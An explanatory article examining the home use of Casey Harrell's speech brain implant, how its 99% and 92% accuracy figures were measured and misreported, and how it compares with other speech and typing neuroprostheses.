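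He produced 1,960,163 words at an average of 56 words per minute, which would take about 580 hours and suggests he was speaking for roughly 15% of the time. The rest of the time included rating and correcting sentences, listening to other people, and periods when the system was idle. Once the cursor was available, he used it for about two hours a day.

Some of the increase after day 281 probably came from leaving the system on. When a researcher was waiting in the room, Harrell had reason to make full use of each session. He produced about 91 sentences an hour up to day 244 and about 45 an hour after that, although his later sentences were longer. His average output still rose from about 100 sentences a day to about 370, counting days without the system.

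A large part of the system's benefit is that the user can leave it running. Most people are silent for much of the day but can speak whenever they want, without booking a time.

### Designing the interface with Harrell

In a research task, the participant is told what to say and when. At home, Harrell needed ways to fix mistakes, send his words to other programs and stop the system from listening. Peracha and colleagues developed these with him over 22 months. They put early versions straight into daily use because they thought laboratory testing would miss many of the problems he would run into at home. They also cite earlier research that found people may abandon assistive devices if designers ignore their opinions.

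While the system is idle, the screen shows Harrell's last sentence, with buttons to play it aloud or type it into his computer. When the software detects attempted speech, it switches to a screen that shows the words as it decodes them. Harrell ends the sentence by selecting "Done" or by pausing for six seconds. He can then correct the text, rate it and return to the idle screen.

Correcting mistakes took the most redesigning. At first, if the decoder got one word wrong, Harrell had to say the whole sentence again, which was impractical. From day 227, he could choose from the five most likely sentences instead. This was quick, but it failed when none of the five was right.

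Starting on day 462, Harrell could select a wrong word and choose a replacement from a list. A language model called ModernBERT suggests the replacements based on the rest of the sentence. Harrell liked this version, but he could not use it to add a missing word or remove an extra one until day 505. The final version shows the suggested sentences and words on one screen, with options to add or delete words, ask for new suggestions or type out a word.

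| Correction screen | Average time spent | Sentences then marked fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences only | 19 seconds | 40% |
| Sentences and words on separate screens | 34 seconds | 41% |
| Both on one screen, with editing tools | 62 seconds | 59% |

The second version took much longer than the first and was barely more successful. The third succeeded more often but took over a minute. Peracha and colleagues conclude that Harrell found the extra accuracy worth the time, which is fair, since he could always skip the correction screen. But the comparison was not controlled. The speech decoder also improved during this period, and Harrell chose which sentences to correct.

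The participant gave a lower estimate in the supplement's written interview, telling Card and colleagues that he could get a sentence completely right about 30–40% of the time, though he could almost always fix a word or two.

Typing out the replacement word worked best. When Harrell did this, 76% of the sentences became fully correct, compared with 65% for the other editing options. He used word correction for 91% of the sentences he fixed successfully, and these averaged 18 words and took 46 seconds each. He fixed the rest by picking a whole sentence, which took 18 seconds on average and suited shorter sentences of about nine words.

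By day 678, Harrell had corrected 23,566 sentences, which averaged 10.5 words. He changed an average of 1.3 words in each. At 18 to 46 seconds per sentence, the corrections would have taken about 120 to 300 hours, on top of his roughly 580 hours of speaking. This estimate excludes failed attempts.

A minute is a long time in a conversation, and Peracha and colleagues point out that a listener can often understand a sentence with a mistake in it. Mistakes matter more in an email or a report, because the reader may not be able to ask the man what he meant.

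### Other changes

Many of the later changes gave Harrell control over something that had previously required help or had no off switch.

| Day | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 295 | The BCI and his own computer were poorly connected | First version of BG Home, a program that links the two |
| 303 | He wanted a rating for sentences that were almost right | "One word wrong" added to the choices |
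| 364 | He needed a care partner to recalibrate the eye tracker | A calibration routine he could start himself |
| 484 | He could not turn off speech detection or sentence ratings | A switch for each |
| 565 | Speech decoding was poorly suited to web addresses and passwords | An on-screen keyboard that he controls by gaze or with the cursor |
| 651 | The interface had bugs and a low frame rate | Rewritten interface code |
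| 654 | He could not easily reuse an earlier sentence | A list of the last five sentences, to play aloud or type again |

Harrell turns the ratings off three or four times a week, for comfort or to speak quickly in an emergency. He estimates that this affects less than 1% of his sentences.

The team added a horn button for getting someone's attention, a swear-word filter the participant can switch on or off, and the sound effects he had asked for. It also built versions of the interface for his iPad and Mac, which need to be on the same local network as the cart.

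Harrell rated the interface highly in surveys, with average scores of 4 to 5 on everything except his reliance on caregivers. But these scores come from one person, and the people who surveyed him had built the system. Harrell had also helped design it and describes the researchers as friends. His near-daily use is stronger evidence that the interface worked for him, because he was free to go back to his head mouse or interpreter.

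### Privacy mode

The system saves Harrell's brain activity and the decoded text, which the team uses to train later decoders. Because he speaks through the system all day, the saved data includes arguments, medical appointments and conversations with his child.

Since day 462, the participant has been able to turn a privacy mode on or off himself at any time. While it is on, a red border appears around the screen, and the system keeps working but stores nothing. The researchers cannot analyse what he says in this mode, so the paper's count of 183,060 sentences presumably excludes those conversations.

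The system gained a privacy mode 181 days after Harrell began using it independently. Until then, he could speak through the implant without a researcher in the room, but doing so always created a record for the research team. The published paper does not report how often he has used the mode since.

Sergey Stavisky told UC Davis Health that, as far as the team knows, the recordings are by far the largest set from one person's brain detailed enough to distinguish single neurons. Card and colleagues will not share the brain data or transcripts from the participant's independent use, to protect his privacy. Other researchers therefore cannot check the decoding of his everyday speech, but they can use the data behind the paper's figures.

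### What he did with it

Harrell gave the team a rough account of an ordinary day. He sends about 20 to 30 one-line messages by text, email, Slack and Signal, and two or three longer ones. He may also add to a shared document or spreadsheet. On workdays he joins several calls, and in the evenings and at weekends he sees or calls friends and family. He uses the implant to give his assistant instructions and feedback, and he usually watches a video or two "as a little treat".

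He rarely leaves the house, so he depends on the internet to shop and manage his finances. He told the researchers that he uses his computer basically the same way as before the disease, only more slowly.

The change in his family life is harder to measure. Before the implant, his interpreter needed near silence to understand even a small part of what he wanted to say. On the second day of testing, he was able to tell his daughter, who was dressed as a cheetah, that he was looking for a cheetah, according to Scientific American.

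Harrell's daughter was seven when he wrote about his routine in June 2026. He could read her a book, help with a problem at school and play Wordle with the family. His favourite part of the day was when she came home, and he enjoyed the noise she made with her friends. He wrote that he could now take over some of the parenting from his wife.

By then, Harrell found his daily life with the implant a little boring to explain. He took that as a good sign, because it meant the technology worked. He still had a list of improvements he wanted, starting with a portable system.

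### Whether he went back to work

Harrell apparently still had a job before the operation, although The Next Web reported that he had returned to full-time work and quoted Brandman as saying that he had "gone back". Card and colleagues write that he used the implant to "sustain full-time employment", which implies that he was already employed, and Harrell has written that before the operation he was afraid of losing his livelihood.

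Scientific American reported in August 2024 that the participant was still an environmental activist and partly credited the BCI for this. Human Progress' *At home brain implant*, an extract from a news report in *Nature*, quotes him as saying the BCI allowed him "to keep working and earn money and insurance for my family".

In his June 2026 essay, however, Harrell says he is "consulting part time after a long career in climate advocacy". The essay and the paper could both be accurate, because the paper's data end on day 678, in May or June 2025, about a year before he wrote the essay. He may have worked full time during the study and reduced his hours later, but these accounts contain no date or reason for any change.

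According to the best-supported account, Harrell kept working with the help of the implant, full time for at least part of the study according to the researchers, and was working part time by June 2026. Nobody knows how long he could have kept working without it as his speech got worse.

### The people who connect him

At 20 minutes a day, setting up the system on 364 days took Harrell's care partners about 120 hours, not counting the time to disconnect him. His wife does much of this work, and he describes her support as "a lot of unpaid labor". The implant also saves his household some work, since nobody has to interpret for him all day and he can do more for himself.

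The care partners have not said on record whether they consider this a good exchange. A journal reviewer asked for their views on how easy the system was to use, how long the training took and how it affected daily life. Card and colleagues replied that the care partners seemed very happy with it in informal conversations. But the care partners were not enrolled in the trial, so the team had no authorisation to publish their comments and had not recorded them. The researchers hope to collect such feedback formally. Their reply also gives no figure for the training time, which another family would want to know before taking on the job.

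## Measuring accuracy and what the 99% figure covers

Card and colleagues measured the implant's accuracy in two ways. In research sessions, they gave Harrell sentences to say and counted the wrong words. The rest of the time, Harrell judged each sentence himself. The 99% figure is the share of words the implant got right in the research sessions. The 92% figure that often appears beside it is a share of sentences, based on Harrell's own judgments.

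### Word error rate

The standard measure for a speech decoder is the word error rate. To calculate it, researchers count the fewest words they would have to replace, remove or add to make the decoded sentence match the intended one, then divide that count by the number of words in the intended sentence.

Suppose Harrell tries to say "please bring the blue cup to my desk" and the screen shows "please bring a blue cup up to desk". "The" has turned into "a", there is an extra "up", and "my" is missing. That makes three errors in eight intended words, so the word error rate is 37.5% and the word accuracy is 62.5%.

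The measure gives every word equal weight. Omitting "the" counts as much as omitting "not", which could reverse the meaning of the sentence. Writing "heir" for "air" also counts as a full error, even though nobody listening to the synthetic voice would notice.

For each session, Card and colleagues add up the errors in all the test sentences and divide by the total number of words, so that very short sentences don't distort the result. If the system made one error in a two-word sentence and none in an 18-word sentence, the average of the two error rates would be 25%, but counting the words together gives one error in 20, or 5%.

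### The copy task

To count errors, the researchers have to know what Harrell meant to say. In the copy task, a sentence appears on the screen and he tries to say it. The decoder receives only his brain activity, not the displayed sentence. Each test session had 50 to 200 sentences, depending on how much time and energy he had.

The team repeated the test periodically and compared his two ways of speaking:

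| Way of speaking | Word accuracy | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Vocalized | Above 99% | 30.6 |
| Silent | 96.5% | 49.7 |

The highest accuracy figure in the paper is 99.2%, which Card and colleagues attribute to the transformer, the speech decoder they introduced around day 600. They do not state in the text which way of speaking produced it, but it was almost certainly vocalized speech, since they report that silent speech reached 96.5%.

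The 99.2% figure also comes from a fairly small test. Only the last three benchmark sessions used the transformer, so the figure covers at most 600 sentences and perhaps as few as 50. In a session of 50 ten-word sentences, four wrong words would give 99.2% accuracy and five would give 99%. The result is still excellent, but the difference between 99.2% and 99% means very little.

According to the paper's abstract, the system "consistently" decoded attempted speech with more than 99% accuracy. That claim is too broad because it leaves out the results for silent speech, and it cannot describe vocalized speech over the whole study either. In their 2024 paper, Card and colleagues reported an average of 97.5% for the last five test sessions, with individual days ranging from 96.7% to 99.0%, so the higher scores must have come later.

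The same 2024 paper gives error rates of 1–2% for people without a speech impairment reading a paragraph aloud and about 5% for automatic speech recognition, such as smartphone dictation. Harrell's vocalized error rate is as low as that of the people reading aloud, and his silent error rate is lower than that of speech recognition. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different sentences and different kinds of mistakes, but it shows that 99% is close to the best anyone could expect from a reading test.

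### Why Harrell speaks silently

Harrell's gradual change from vocalized to silent speech was his own choice. The researchers encouraged him to do whatever felt natural and sustainable, partly because fatigue is common in advanced ALS.

One of the journal's reviewers asked why silent speech was more effective. Card and colleagues replied that Harrell could speak faster that way, but the decoder made more mistakes. He had told them that producing sound tired him. He could also correct mistakes on the screen, which made a less accurate but easier method acceptable.

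At the speeds in the copy task, silent speech produces about 48 correct words a minute, compared with about 30 for vocalized speech. But it also produces a wrong word about every 35 seconds, while vocalized speech produces one every three minutes or more.

Whether silent speech saves time depends on how many mistakes he fixes. Saying a hundred ten-word sentences would take him about 33 minutes with sound and 20 without. If errors fell at random, about 10 of the vocalized sentences and 30 of the silent ones would contain a mistake. Peracha and colleagues found that a successful word-by-word correction took him 46 seconds on average, although mostly on longer sentences. At that rate, fixing the 20 extra sentences would take about 15 minutes, more than the roughly 13 minutes he saved by speaking silently. Silent speech takes less effort either way, but it is therefore better suited to conversation,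 where he can leave small mistakes alone, than to a document that has to be perfect.

It is less clear why the decoder is less accurate on silent speech. The researchers suspect that Harrell moves his mouth more strongly and precisely when he tries to make sound, which would produce a clearer brain signal. Their recordings only partly support this, because the array in area 55b, one of the two best for speech, responded more strongly to silent attempts.

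Speed could be part of the reason too. At 30.6 words per minute, each word takes about two seconds, and the phoneme network produces 25 sets of probabilities in that time. At 49.7 words per minute, it produces only 15 per word. Card and colleagues observed that his speaking rate affected accuracy in everyday use, but they did not report testing slow silent speech, which could separate the effect of speed from that of leaving out the sound.

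In everyday use, Harrell averaged 56 words per minute, about eight times the speed of his interpreter or his head mouse. His average was still only about a third of the 160 words per minute that *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* gives for natural conversation.

Almost all of his gain in speed since 2024 seems to have come from switching to silent speech. His vocalized speed in the copy task was 31.6 words per minute in the 2024 paper and 30.6 in the 2026 one. A better decoder made his vocalized speech more accurate but no faster, because he could speak only as fast as he could move the muscles he had left.

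### Sentences with no answer key

During personal use, nobody but Harrell knows what he is trying to say, so the researchers cannot calculate a word error rate. He rates each sentence instead, as "correct", "one word wrong", "mostly correct" or "incorrect". These are the results for the whole study:

| Result | Share of sentences | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% | 97,600 |
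| Correct after Harrell fixed it | 12.9% | 23,600 |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% | 47,800 |
| Incorrect | 7.7% | 14,100 |

Card and colleagues do not give a separate total for "one word wrong", which presumably falls under "mostly correct". The last row is 183,060 minus the other three rows.

The first three rows add up to the 92% in the paper's abstract, which describes these as sentences that Harrell labelled as decoded at least mostly correctly. However, that figure includes sentences he had to repair. NIH reports that he rated 79% as correct or mostly correct and was able to correct another 13%.

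The 92% figure probably still describes the decoder's first attempts fairly. Harrell changed only 12.7% of the words in the sentences he corrected, so most of those sentences would have counted as at least "mostly correct" if he had left them alone. But only a little over half of all his sentences needed no correction.

With Harrell's permission, the paper includes examples of each rating:

| Rating | Text on the screen |
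|---|---|
| Correct | "he wants a work plan before he leaves to go back to australia" |
| One word wrong | "thank you and i will have this later" |
| Mostly correct | "very decision because you will see so many jokes" |
| Incorrect | "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" |

The "mostly correct" example makes very little sense, although Harrell judged most of its words to be right. In Card and colleagues' supplement, he explained that he counts a sentence with more than one mistake as "mostly correct" if at least two-thirds of its words are right. The example has nine words, so if he meant to say nine, up to three could be wrong. A mistake in the opening words can hide what the rest is about.

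The rule is about words and not meaning, so a sentence can also be rated "incorrect" when part of it is clear. Harrell gave that rating to a sentence that begins "that is not what i am talking about", which a listener would understand, but goes on to include the nonsensical phrase "premium waters for the anna doll".

A 12-word sentence can therefore count as "mostly correct" with two wrong words or with four. Harrell estimates that most of the "mostly correct" sentences longer than ten words are between 85% and 95% right, well above his minimum. But a decoder that got only 70% of the words right in every sentence would still score 100% on this scale, because all of its sentences would be "mostly correct".

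### Where the headlines went wrong

The line under The Next Web's headline combines 2 million words, 56 words per minute, 99% accuracy "in controlled tests" and the absence of researchers, but these facts come from two different situations. The 2 million words and 56 words per minute come from personal use, in which Harrell mostly spoke silently. The 99% comes from researcher-run sessions in which he vocalized prompted sentences at about 31 words per minute. Further down, the article does separate the test score from his ratings.

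Nobody has reported a word accuracy for Harrell at 56 words per minute. The nearest measurement is 96.5%, for silent speech at 49.7 words per minute. At 56 words per minute, the headline accuracy of 99% would mean a wrong word about every 107 seconds, while 96.5% would mean one about every 31 seconds. Errors could be more frequent still if his speech was harder to decode in conversation than in a test.

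The university's own announcement also makes it easy to assume that the 99% applies to Harrell's faster speech. UC Davis Health describes the figure as the result of controlled testing, but it also quotes Stavisky as saying that the system is "even more accurate (99%), keeping up as he attempts to speak faster". The system did improve in both accuracy and speed, but it reached 99% while Harrell was speaking at his old speed, and it was less accurate when he spoke faster.

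The journal publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026), describes the 99% figure more carefully, as a result of structured testing. It lists consistently high accuracy in natural conversation among the things researchers still have to achieve.

Every session in the study, including the copy tasks, took place in Harrell's home, so it is misleading to describe the difference as one between the laboratory and the home. The tests differed in that he had a sentence to read, researchers ran the session and the number of sentences was limited.

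### From words to whole sentences

A small error rate per word becomes a much larger one per sentence. Harrell's 1,960,163 words made up 183,060 sentences, an average of 10.7 words each. If every word had the same chance of being right, and a mistake in one word did not affect the others, the share of perfect sentences would be:

share of perfect sentences = (word accuracy)^(words per sentence)

If word accuracy is 99% and errors are independent, a 10.7-word sentence has about a 90% chance of being fully correct (0.99^10.7). Harrell rated only 53.3% of his sentences as correct right away, which would correspond to a word accuracy of about 94% (0.533^(1 ÷ 10.7)).

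Silent speech reached 96.5% accuracy in the copy task, and at that rate the same formula predicts that 68% of sentences would be perfect. So switching from vocalized to silent speech could explain more than half of the gap between 90% and 53%. Other differences between prompted and everyday speech would have to explain the rest.

The 94% is a rough guide and should not replace the 99% in headlines, partly because errors tend to come in groups. Harrell says the decoder sometimes gets "off track" and ruins the whole sentence. If 100 ten-word sentences contained 60 wrong words scattered at random, about 54 sentences would be perfect. If the same 60 errors came in groups of three, with one group to a sentence, 80 would be perfect. So if errors are grouped, a score of only 53.3% would suggest a word accuracy below 94%.

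Differences in sentence length have a similar effect. If half of the sentences had two words and half had 20, a word accuracy of 94% would make about 59% of the sentences perfect, compared with 51% if all of them had 11 words. So here too, a given share of perfect sentences would correspond to a lower word accuracy than the simple formula suggests.

Harrell's ratings allow a second estimate of word accuracy that does not depend on how the errors are spread. In the sentences he corrected, 12.7% of the words were wrong before correction. His own estimate for longer "mostly correct" sentences suggests that about 10% of their words were wrong. In the "incorrect" sentences, anywhere from just over a third to all of the words could be wrong. If the sentences in each group had the same average length, overall word accuracy before corrections would be between 88% and 93%.

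Both estimates might be too pessimistic. Word accuracy was 96.3% in the 925 conversational sentences that the researchers checked for the 2024 paper. But those sentences came from the first few months, when Harrell spoke more slowly, so they cannot show how accurate the decoding was in his later conversations.

The 53.3% also shouldn't be compared directly with the 99.2%, because it averages over nearly two years of changes to the system, while the 99.2% describes only the newest version. The researchers' timing analysis includes 24,145 everyday sentences from the transformer, about 13% of the study's total. Even if that analysis missed some transformer sentences, the older network must have produced most of the sentences Harrell rated, and a software bug made it perform worse for part of that time.

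Card and colleagues found that a significantly higher proportion of sentences were correct in later months, and the paper's chart of daily ratings marks when the main changes took place. An earlier version of the paper had a separate breakdown for sentences after day 412, when the team fixed the bug, but they removed it to make room for charts of sentence length. A reviewer had suggested another breakdown from day 600, which would have given the best available estimate of how well the new decoder worked in daily life.

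Everyday speech is harder to decode, even with the same decoder. Harrell uses the system when he is tired as well as alert, and he talks about whatever he likes. In 2024, the team found that accuracy was higher for words that had appeared more often in the training data, so rare words and specialist terms are likely to cause more errors. Card and colleagues also list topic as one of the influences on his everyday accuracy.

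### Very long and very short utterances

Harrell often runs several sentences together, and the system counts the result as one. This lowers his ratings even if the decoder is no worse at recognising each word, because a single mistake anywhere prevents the whole utterance from being correct. The simple formula gives these shares of perfect utterances:

| Length | 99% word accuracy | 96.5% | 94.3% |
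|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 97% | 90% | 84% |
| 10 words | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| 20 words | 82% | 49% | 31% |
| 40 words | 67% | 24% | 10% |

The average length of his utterances increased during the study, so his ratings would have fallen if the decoder had stayed the same. They rose instead, which suggests that the decoder improved more than the percentages alone indicate.

The longest utterance the system decoded correctly had 215 words, which would take nearly four minutes to say at his average speed. If every word had a 94.3% chance of being right, the chance of getting 215 in a row would be about one in 300,000. At 99%, it would be about one in nine. So his word accuracy must have been much higher at some times than at others.

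Harrell finds utterances of about three words or fewer the least reliable, although the formula predicts that the shortest ones should do best. In a long sentence, the system can use the surrounding words to correct one that the phoneme network has decoded poorly, but it has no such context when Harrell says a single word.

His two-thirds rule also penalizes errors more in short utterances. With two wrong words, he would rate a three-word utterance "incorrect", because only a third of it is right, but a ten-word sentence would still be "mostly correct".

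Harrell suspects that most of his completely incorrect sentences come from his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word". If he says a difficult word by itself and the decoder gets it wrong, he may try again several times, and each failure counts as another incorrect sentence. He told the researchers that removing these attempts would produce "very different data". They have not published such an analysis, but if he is right, the 7.7% figure overstates how often the system got a first attempt wrong.

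Some of the "incorrect" sentences may not have been speech. The researchers do not say how they counted the 3,714 sentences that appeared when Harrell was probably tired or asleep. If they counted all of them as incorrect, those sentences would account for about two of the 7.7 percentage points.

### How far to trust the ratings

Harrell had good reason to rate strictly, because the decoder learns from his ratings, and the researchers regularly checked that he understood the scale. To prevent accidental presses, they adjusted the size of the buttons and how long he had to look at them. Harrell says he presses the wrong button on less than 1% of sentences. If he is right, he made fewer than 1,831 such mistakes in the whole study, which could change each percentage by no more than one point.

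A more serious possibility is that he doesn't notice some errors. The language models choose real words that fit together, so a wrong "a" or "the" can be easy to miss, especially in an utterance of 50 words or more. Someone in the middle of a conversation may not reread every word before pressing a button. Any errors he missed would make his ratings overstate the decoder's accuracy.

The missing sentences probably matter less. Harrell estimates that he switches the rating feature off for less than 1% of what he says. The results also leave out everything he said in privacy mode. Nobody has reported how much that was, but there is no obvious reason private conversations would be much easier or harder to decode.

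One reviewer asked whether the team had tried to measure how accurate the ratings were. Card and colleagues replied that they were unsure how to do so objectively, because they could not reasonably ask Harrell what he had meant by every imperfect sentence. Asking about 183,060 sentences would have been impractical, but a random sample of a few hundred would have been enough for a useful estimate.

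The team had already used a similar method for the 2024 paper. Of 1,189 conversational sentences, they counted only the 925 whose intended words they knew from asking Harrell and from looking at the context and the decoded phonemes. They warned that the error rate of 3.7% might be too high because it left out the other sentences. In one session, they checked all 43 sentences (873 words) with him and found that 2.5% of the words were wrong.

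That session is the best direct evidence that the system can be almost as accurate in free conversation as in the copy task, where the error rate at the time was also about 2.5%. But it was a single session in the first few months, when he was speaking at about 30 words per minute and researchers were present. A similar check of his later conversations, at his current speed and with the transformer, would replace the estimates of 88% to 94% with a measured figure.

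## Making it work for other patients

Card and colleagues studied one man, Harrell, who was in some ways a favourable case. More than 90% of his electrodes worked, compared with an average of about a third in earlier BrainGate participants. His ALS progressed slowly, he could control his eyes well, and he had people at home to connect him to the system every day. Other people with paralysis have used implants to produce speech or text, and their results help separate what the method can do from what was particular to Harrell.

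| Participant | Cause | Electrodes | Words per minute | Word accuracy | Place of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey Harrell, UC Davis | ALS | 256, in the brain | 30.6 with sound, 49.7 silent | Above 99%, 96.5% | Home |
| Pat Bennett, Stanford, 2023 | ALS | 256, in the brain | 62 | 76.2% | Research sessions |
| Woman at UC San Francisco (UCSF), 2023 | Stroke | Grid on the surface | 78 | 74.5% | Research sessions |
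| Three people at UCSF, 2026 | Paralysis of varying severity | Grid on the surface | – | – | Research sessions |
| Two BrainGate typists, 2026 | ALS; spinal cord injury | In the brain | Up to 22 | 98.4% at best | Trial sessions |
| Woman in the Netherlands, 2016–2024 reports | ALS | On the surface, fully implanted | About 0.4 | – | Home |
| Woman in Michigan, 2026 | Motor neuron disease | 421, in the brain, fully implanted | – | – | Trial sessions |

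The table can't be used to rank these systems because the tests differed. The decoder for the woman at UCSF had a vocabulary of 1,024 words, while Harrell's and Bennett's had 125,000. The typing speed is one person's best result. A dash marks a result announced without a comparable figure.

### Pat Bennett and the UCSF participants

The ALS of Pat Bennett, the participant in Willett and colleagues' 2023 study, began in the brain stem, according to *Brain implants, software guide speech-disabled person’s intended words to computer screen* (Goldman, 2023). She lost her speech while she could still walk, dress herself and type, though typing was getting harder. Harrell lost those abilities before his speech, so he also needed a cursor decoder, whereas Bennett could still use a computer with her fingers.

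Bennett had as many electrodes as Harrell, but with a 50-word vocabulary, her decoder got 9.1% of words wrong and his got 0.4% wrong. Half of her electrodes were in the unproductive area 44, which probably explains part of the gap.

Software also accounts for a good deal of it. With the large vocabulary, later decoders run on stored recordings got 5.8% of her words wrong instead of 23.8%, so her brain signals contained much more information than the first decoder could extract. That is encouraging for patients whose electrodes end up in less favourable places than Harrell's.

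Bennett's higher speed of 62 words per minute came with a 23.8% error rate, so she produced about 47 correct words a minute, almost the same as Harrell does silently. She also produced about 15 wrong words a minute, while he produces fewer than two. If errors fell at random, only about 7% of her ten-word sentences would have been perfect, compared with 70% of his. With Bennett's error rate, Willett was right to describe the 2023 system as "not an actual device people can use in everyday life".

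The woman at UCSF had lost her speech to a stroke, not ALS. HealthDay's *ALS Robbed Her of Speech, But Technology Is Changing That* reports that she reached nearly 80 words per minute, spoken by a computer voice. Her results show that the approach can work for more than one disease, as long as the part of the cortex that plans speech movements is undamaged.

In September 2026, the UCSF group reported a system that decodes speech and gestures together. According to NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026), three people with surface electrodes tried to say set phrases, make gestures such as a wave or a thumbs-up, or do both at once. Two used the system to control a full-body avatar on a screen.

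The brain activity for doing both was very different from what the researchers had expected, which was roughly the sum of the two separate patterns. Decoders worked better on combined attempts when they had been trained on them. Harrell may have had a similar problem when speaking slowed his cursor. If the UCSF finding also applies to cursors, having him speak during some of the calibration game might help.

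### How much training each new patient needs

A decoder trained on one person's brain does not simply work in another's, because the electrodes land on different neurons, so researchers have to collect training data from each patient. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* calls this a major barrier to making the devices practical and widely available.

Training a decoder takes much less work than it used to, at least for people with electrodes inside the brain. Bennett repeated 260 to 480 sentences in each of about 25 sessions of roughly four hours, or about 6,500 to 12,000 sentences in all. Harrell's decoder reached 90.2% accuracy with the same vocabulary after 473 sentences. If another patient's electrodes worked as well as his, collecting the first training data would take an afternoon or two.

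A patient with weaker signals would need more data and might never reach the same accuracy. So the surgery, the choice of sites and the number of working electrodes look like bigger obstacles than the training time.

### Typing with attempted finger movements

Two participants in the BrainGate trial, one with advanced ALS and the other with a spinal cord injury, communicate by trying to type. In the method Mass General Brigham describes, a standard keyboard appears on the screen, and each letter corresponds to one finger moving up, moving down or curling. Ten fingers with three movements each would give 30 combinations, enough for the alphabet. The participant attempts the movements, a decoder turns the brain activity into letters, and a language model corrects the result.

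The participants could calibrate the system with as few as 30 sentences. One of them reached 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. That is about one wrong word every three minutes, close to Harrell's rate when he speaks aloud. The previous record for writing with such an implant also relied on a hand movement. In 2021, a paralysed man imagined writing letters by hand and produced 90 characters, or 18 words, per minute, according to Goldman.

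Typing is slower than decoding speech, but it may be better for some people. Someone whose stroke has damaged the speech motor cortex could use the hand area instead. Typing letter by letter should also make it easier to write surnames and other unusual words, for which Harrell has to switch to a spelling mode. A person with a spinal cord injury may speak well and want only a fast way to write.

### Seven years with a surface implant

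The longest home use comes from a much simpler device. In 2016, Vansteensel and colleagues reported on a woman in the Netherlands with late-stage ALS. Surgeons had placed strips of electrodes on the surface of her motor cortex and a transmitter under the skin of her chest, with nothing passing through the skin. The computer treated her attempts to move her hand as clicks, which she used to choose letters or groups of letters as they lit up in turn.

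She typed about two letters a minute, so a ten-word sentence would take her around 25 minutes. She still used the implant for about seven years because it worked in places and at times when her eye tracker didn't. She used it more as the disease weakened her control of her eyes.

About six years after the operation she began to use it less, and she stopped when it no longer responded reliably. Vansteensel and colleagues reported in 2024 that they had found no technical fault, but that her brain signals had weakened and scans showed her brain had shrunk. They concluded that ALS had probably made the implant ineffective, although they could not rule out other explanations.

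This is the most worrying result for anyone hoping that Harrell's implant will last. The reported data on him end after 678 days, while her implant was still useful after six years, so his steady signals so far cannot show that he will escape the same decline. Better electrodes would not solve the problem if the neurons that produce the commands have died.

Harrell might do better than she did. His decoder draws on 256 electrodes and can adjust to changes in the pattern, while hers looked for one kind of change in the signal. Her disease was also much more advanced when she received her implant. But if patients do lose the signal in the last stage of ALS, the implant may stop working for them just when they have no other way to communicate.

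### People who cannot attempt speech

A person whose speech muscles are completely paralyzed could still use a system like Harrell's by trying to speak, as long as their cortex produces the motor commands for speech.

Some people cannot attempt to speak because of damage to the cortex or because the effort is too tiring. They might instead use imagined speech, forming words internally without trying to say them. Science News' *New brain implants ‘read’ words directly from people’s thoughts* describes two early studies that decoded words from internal speech. Leigh Hochberg, who directs the BrainGate trial, saw the studies as more evidence of the "extraordinary potential" of brain implants.

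Paradromics, a Texas company testing its own speech implant, has also found distinct neural patterns for attempted and imagined speech in its first participant. But telling the two apart is much easier than decoding imagined sentences, for which the company has not announced an accuracy. A decoder for imagined speech would also need to reliably distinguish what the user wants to say aloud from what he is only thinking.

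Training the decoder would be difficult with a patient who cannot speak, move or direct their gaze. Harrell could read the prompts, and he uses his eyes to confirm which sentences are right. Such a patient would give researchers no outward sign of following the instructions and would have no easy way to tell them when the decoder is wrong.

The trials exclude many of these people. UC Davis' *Connect-One*, the listing for the Paradromics trial, requires volunteers to already have a reliable way to communicate. This makes sense in a first safety trial, where participants have to give consent and report problems, but it leaves out the people with the greatest need.

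Other rules narrow the group further. Participants must depend on a wheelchair, have severely impaired arms and hands, have a care partner for the whole study and live within four hours of one of the three sites. Bennett would not have qualified in 2023, because she could still walk and type. People who have a pacemaker or regularly need MRI scans cannot join. Even if the trial succeeds, its results will come from a small part of the population that might want the device.

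### Wireless implants

Harrell mainly wants the technology to be wireless and portable, and to turn his brain activity directly into a voice.

Removing the cables would also remove the pedestals in Harrell's scalp, the daily cleaning they require, and the risk of infection where they pass through the skin. The Dutch woman's implant was already wireless in 2016, but it only had to transmit enough information to detect a click. Harrell's electrodes produce 7.68 million measurements a second. A fully implanted speech device has to process or transmit data from hundreds of electrodes without using too much power or heating the tissue around it.

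Two companies have begun trials of such devices for speech.

| | Connect-One | VOICE |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Paradromics | Neuralink |
| Implant | 421 electrodes, with a transceiver in the chest | Skull-mounted and wireless |
| Planned participants | 2 | 6 |
| Start | FDA permission in November 2025, first implant in June 2026 | October 2025 |
| Public result | Unprompted speech, September 2026 | Demonstration of speech, March 2026 |
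| Approved for sale | No | No |

In *University of Michigan implants first-in-human Paradromics wireless brain-computer interface*, Fromson describes the Connexus device, whose electrodes record from individual neurons. The signals travel to a small unit in the chest, which sends them to a receiver outside the body. In June 2025, a surgeon temporarily placed the device in a patient during epilepsy surgery to check that it could record safely.

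The first long-term user is a Michigan woman in her sixties. Her husband can often understand her remaining speech, but other people find it much harder. In September, Paradromics (2026) announced that she had used the implant to answer open-ended questions and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. The decoder got every word right in her first unscripted sentence, "Okay, I have a lot to say", and in her 20-word message to future volunteers.

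Those two utterances total 27 words. If the decoder were 96.5% accurate, as Harrell's was for silent speech, it would get 27 words in a row right about 38% of the time, compared with about 6% at 90% accuracy. The result suggests the decoder works well, but the company chose which sentences to publish and gave no overall speed or error rate. The phone call is also much less demanding than Harrell's months of daily use.

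Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, has also released a demonstration. Noqta's *Neuralink's VOICE Trial Restores Speech for ALS Patient Using Brain Implant* (2026) reports that Kenneth Shock, a man with ALS, used the company's N1 implant to turn his brain signals into audible speech while he was silent. Noqta calls these signals "silent thoughts", which could mislead readers, because Harrell, who also speaks silently most of the time, does it by mouthing words.

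Clinical Trials Finder's *VOICE* describes the Neuralink trial as an early feasibility study, a small first test of whether a device is safe and seems to work. The full results may not be public for years. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists a completion date of October 2028 and a legal reporting deadline of October 2029, and the company had reported no results when the site last checked in May 2026.

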